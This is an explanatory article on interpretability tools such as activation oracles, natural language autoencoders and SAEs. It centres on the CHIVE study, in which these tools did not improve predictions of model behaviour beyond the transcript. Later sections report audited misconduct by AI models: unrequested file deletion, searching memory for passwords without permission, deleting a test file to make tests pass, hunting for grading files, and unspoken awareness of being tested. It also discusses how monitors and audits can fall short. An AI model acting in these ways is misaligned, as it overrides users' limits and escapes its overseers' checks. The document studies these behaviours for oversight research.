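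*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such readers on several kinds of question with known answers, including what instructions the target had received and which words came before or after the activation. The main tests used information outside that training. The readers could recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had added to a target by fine-tuning, even when the prompt contained no sign of them and the readers had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On all four main tasks, they did at least as well as earlier methods with internal access.

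Tests with planted secrets show that an activation reader can extract hidden information. They don't show how often it invents an answer when there is no secret, and wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones. The reader may also work out the answer from the prompt, since much of the prompt's text can be recovered from the activations. If a reader is right 80% of the time, and an ordinary model given only the text is right 70% of the time, access to the activations adds at most ten percentage points. This comparison requires no knowledge of the target's mechanism, so researchers can run it on any model.

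A natural language autoencoder does not need questions with known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. With $h$ for the activation, $\hat h$ for the reconstruction and $\bar h$ for the average activation, a common score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

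A score of 0.7 means that the text preserves 70% of the variation, not that 70% of its statements are true. The two models might use particular words as a private code, or the description might include a false but plausible detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction. Rewording a description without changing its meaning would expose a code, because the reconstruction should get worse. To test one statement causally, a researcher can change it, rebuild the activation from the edited text, and patch the result into the target. If "plans to end the line with rabbit" becomes "plans to end the line with habit", the poem should change accordingly.

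Reading one activation takes little compute, but a large model with 60 layers produces 60,000 of them in a 1,000-token answer, counting one per token per layer. Someone still has to choose which ones to read, and the tools that read activations have so far failed to help people predict what a model will do.

### When the cause is many steps back

Choosing where to look is harder when the model works as an agent. For example, a coding agent might misread a unit of measurement in a file at step 3, write the wrong figure in its notes, and delete the wrong data at step 50. An attribution graph for the deletion command may correctly show that the model copied a number from its notes, but it would not show the misreading at step 3 that made the number wrong.

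Researchers cannot easily use gradients to trace the error back either. Between steps, the agent chooses words, runs programs and reads their results, and gradients do not pass through actions such as deleting a file or searching the web. An alternative is to change one step and rerun everything after it. Because the agent's choices are partly random, researchers have to do this many times and compare the failure rates with and without the change. To reliably detect a drop in failures from 60% to 40%, they need about 95 runs of each kind.

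Finding the origin of one failure in a 50-step task by testing every step this way means rerunning 49 later steps after a change at step 1, 48 after a change at step 2, and so on, for a total of 1,225 steps. Repeating each test 95 times brings the total to more than 116,000 steps, not counting the unchanged runs.

A binary search reduces the work. The researcher restarts the agent several times from the middle of the record. The cause is probably earlier if the agent nearly always fails from there, and later if it often succeeds. About six such tests, each halving the remaining steps, can narrow 50 steps down to one. But the search assumes a single turning point, and an agent may fail because of several small errors that would each have been harmless alone.

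Finding the step only shows where to begin the internal analysis. Suppose the path from the misread unit to the deleted data runs through five model decisions. If researchers can explain each decision with the one-in-four success rate of Anthropic's graphs, they will explain all five about 0.1% of the time, assuming successes are independent.

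## Whether explanations help predict real behaviour

Researchers can test an explanation of an ordinary model without knowing the model's true mechanism by checking whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do. The explanation's utility is the reader's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, so it depends on what other information the reader has. Suppose a reader predicts correctly 50% of the time by guessing, 70% with only a tool's output, and 74% with only the transcript (the text of the prompt and the response). The output adds 20 points over guessing. But if a reader with both the transcript and the output still scores 74%, the output only repeated what the transcript already showed, and its utility to that reader is zero. Auditors nearly always have the transcript, so accuracy with the transcript alone is the right baseline.

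### Finding behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this test to behaviour that arose by itself in ordinary models. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd responses and then edits the prompt to find out what caused them. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
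2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the fixed question to all of them.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops investigations with low scores.

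In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining some code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The agent's edits narrowed down the cause:

| Prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
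| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |

Names that suggest an upper and a lower limit mislead the model, and the surrounding code makes little difference.

The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but this may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can reach 13 points, so excluding changes between 15 and 50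 points keeps chance from deciding many of the labels.

The false claims are still plausible, because the agent thought those edits were worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not replicate, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A full evaluation run cost about $3,300 in calls to Claude, or roughly $1.90 per investigation.

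### No gain over the transcript

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three further conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. An activation oracle answered Claude's questions about a chosen stretch of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the activations in words, at up to 32 tokens per call. An SAE listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their automated labels. Claude could not use steering or patching, because changing the target would let it more or less run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

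The table shows each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to overturn this result, but the tools did not help in any of them. Varying the number of calls and tokens changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, always within the margin of error. They also had another model search overnight for better prompts and settings, and they repeated the test on a second target, Qwen3-8B, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims from before the filtering.

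When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the transcript alone gave a score of 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues then kept only the claims about which the transcript-only predictor was unsure, which lowered the baseline to 0.78. The tools still added nothing, so the high baseline alone does not explain why they failed to help. However, the best possible score is unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them.

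### The missing causal link

Each claim connects something in the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always described both, but rarely included a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model check the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims. It found the cause stated explicitly for three of them (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcripts, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

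Vaguer hints were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If true and false claims are equally likely, finding a hint should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to only about 61%. Most of that information was already in the transcript, and adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by 0.001.

The NLA changed Opus's answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. Utility over the whole set was about −2 percentage points.

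When an explanation doesn't mention a cause, that is only weak evidence that the cause is absent, and predictions based on such omissions can be right or wrong, as two examples from earlier runs show. In the first, Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. The claim was that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change this recommendation. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the addition would have no effect. In the second, Gemma had to write an introduction for a video titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and invented a story about the actor's charity work. The descriptions at the word "Crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor expected that changing "Crew" to "Fans"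 would have no effect, but the change removed the charity story.

All three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. The difference is likely due to the readable trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). An auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. This doesn't work when an ordinary word in the prompt causes the behaviour, because the concept is supposed to be active there.

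Activations at a single point may not contain the causal link, in which case researchers would need to study the weights or circuits. Or the link may be there, and better tools could reveal it. Gradients, which helped in *Pando*, might also reveal it, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test them.

### Training models on the experiments

The same experiments can teach a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about itself and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had also run the investigations of its own behaviour, so its training did not depend on a stronger model.

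They then tested both models on a task that the training did not include. Each prompt contained a hint, either the user's opinion about a moral dispute or a cue in an exam question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, which was true in half the cases. The error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report imply these accuracies:

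| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped every time, but the trained model beat Opus only once. On new claims from CHIVE, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

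Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models therefore probably learned how the target tends to behave, which another model can learn equally well, rather than how to observe their own internal states.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations improved the predictions of weaker readers, such as Gemma-3-12B, but misled the strongest ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends partly on its reader, and a single score for a tool can obscure opposite effects on different readers.

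Other researchers have begun to reuse CHIVE. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applied it to Qwen3.6-27B to produce 4,520 training questions about how often a behaviour occurs after an edit. The correct answer is 0% for 1,608 questions, so a model that always answered 0% would be exactly right 36% of the time. Results on such data need to be compared with this constant guess as well as with the predictions of a reader of the transcript.

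### Causes in the prompt and causes in the network

CHIVE identifies causes in the prompt, but auditors often want to know which internal state leads to a behaviour. In the coding example, the parameter names are the cause in the prompt. The cause inside Gemma might be an expectation that the function returns a number between "min" and "max", which is close to the NLA's explanation. To test this, a researcher would keep the prompt unchanged, suppress that representation and see whether the error disappears.

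A tool can identify how a model interpreted a prompt but not which detail led to that interpretation, or the reverse. For example, it might correctly detect that a model treated a prompt as a likely test without showing which detail was responsible. Editing the prompt might identify the detail, such as an implausible company name, but not how the model interpreted it.

Prompt edits are also of little use when nobody can write the edit that is needed. In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the CHIVE study, a co-author imagines a model that refrains from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. Researchers would ideally compare more and less realistic versions of the scenario, but a convincing test in which a model could kill a person is very hard to build. The co-author lowered their opinion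 of the tools after the CHIVE result, but noted that the study did not test them where they had seemed most promising.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out two more differences from real audits. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and a more sophisticated behaviour may have a clearer internal representation. Audits also tend to include claims about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate, which is again a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive without an intervention.

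The CHIVE study uses a proxy task, since anyone who can run the target model could try the edit directly. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. Still, failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes is a bad sign for harder ones.

### Audits that included an intervention

Some audits have also tested what the tools reported. The most detailed examples come from Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The experiments used early versions of the model, which misbehaved more often than the final one.

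In one investigation, Anthropic's researchers studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and let the model continue many times while they steered it. Vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration or paranoia, and for traits such as "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Without steering, activity along the positive emotion vectors was also higher than usual before destructive actions, and activity along the negative ones was lower.

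This is good evidence for an internal cause, because the correlation and the intervention agree and the direction of the effect was surprising. It is less clear how much of the behaviour these vectors explain, since the researchers tried many candidates and reported the groups with reliable effects.

In a second experiment, a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model stop and refuse, although someone relying on the label might have expected amplification to make the search more likely. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then went back to ordinary ways of doing the task. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. Without the intervention, an auditor who knew when the feature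 was active could still have misjudged its effect on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Its activation reader found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions, or 0.3%. In simulated safety tests, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, usually unspoken. Researchers then suppressed three vectors related to tests and monitoring, with random vectors as a control. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often. Deception increased only slightly, and effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The random controls make it less likely that these changes came from general damage to the model.

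Other findings in the system card have no such support. In one example, a model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and it deleted one of those files. The activation reader's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, although the model itself never mentioned it. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of grading affected the model's choice, and its SAE showed no sign of them. The system prompt had also told the model that most of its reward came from passing the tests, so someone reading only the transcript might have suspected that the model was thinking about grading.

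### Whether auditors needed the tool

An intervention can confirm a cause without showing that researchers needed an interpretability tool to suspect it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing the word with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The descriptions led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with responses left in the original language.

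The researchers also tested an NLA description causally. While Opus was writing a rhyming couplet, the NLA described a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, which supports the description of the plan but also shows that editing it gave only imperfect control over the plan.

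Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model could guess the causes in four of these case studies without the tool. They described each behaviour to two older versions of Claude, whose training predated the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. For the language switching, one model had it in the first three in all ten attempts and the other in six of ten. People who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and someone would still have to pick out the correct guess from the wrong ones. Even so, the NLA's advantage in these cases may have been small.

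Anthropic's study of emotion vectors in Claude measured the model's preferences among 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. Steering with the vectors changed the preferences, which is evidence of a causal role. The vectors' activity also strongly predicted the preferences, but most people could guess which of those two activities Claude would prefer. To find out whether the vectors help predict Claude's preferences, researchers would need to compare the vectors' predictions with those of someone who had only read the list of activities.

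OpenAI has found internal causes of emergent misalignment, a behaviour that lies between planted and natural. It occurs when developers train a model on bad advice about one narrow topic and the model becomes malicious on unrelated ones. Researchers compared the model before and after this training and identified the SAE features whose activity increased most. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, several of these features represented misaligned personas and were causally linked to the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, note that this comparison requires models from both before and after the problematic training. An auditor who has only the finished model cannot use this method.

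### SAEs on practical tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind got disappointing results from SAE classifiers on a task where researchers already knew what they were looking for, so they could train a simple classifier directly on the activations instead. CHIVE adds a second kind of practical task on which SAEs did not help.

Results for steering have improved. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that SAE features work much better when researchers select them by their effect on the output. For monitoring, the Mythos Preview system card gives examples of what SAE features caught but doesn't compare them with other methods. Anthropic flagged training transcripts on which certain features reached the top 1% of their usual range, grouped the transcripts automatically and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. A feature for "strategic manipulation" flagged an episode in which the model was searching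 for the files that defined its grading. This was useful, but a language model reading the same transcripts might have flagged the search too. To test whether SAEs add anything, researchers could have both methods flag the same number of transcripts and count the real problems each one finds.

### Human readers

Nearly all the readers in these tests are language models. The closest study with people is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which teams of researchers investigated a model trained to have a hidden misaligned objective, without knowing what the objective was. Because the study tested whole investigations, it does not show how much an explanation alone helps people predict behaviour. Measuring that would require comparable people to make the same predictions with and without the explanation.

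Such a study would be feasible with CHIVE's claims. If people are right 74% of the time with the transcript, a study would need about 770 predictions in each group to reliably detect an improvement to 80%. If each person judged 40 claims, that would take about 20 people per group, plus somewhat more because one person's answers are not independent. Researchers would also have to record each participant's expertise. The explanations that helped weak models made strong ones worse, and nobody knows whether a human auditor would be more like a weak model or a strong one.
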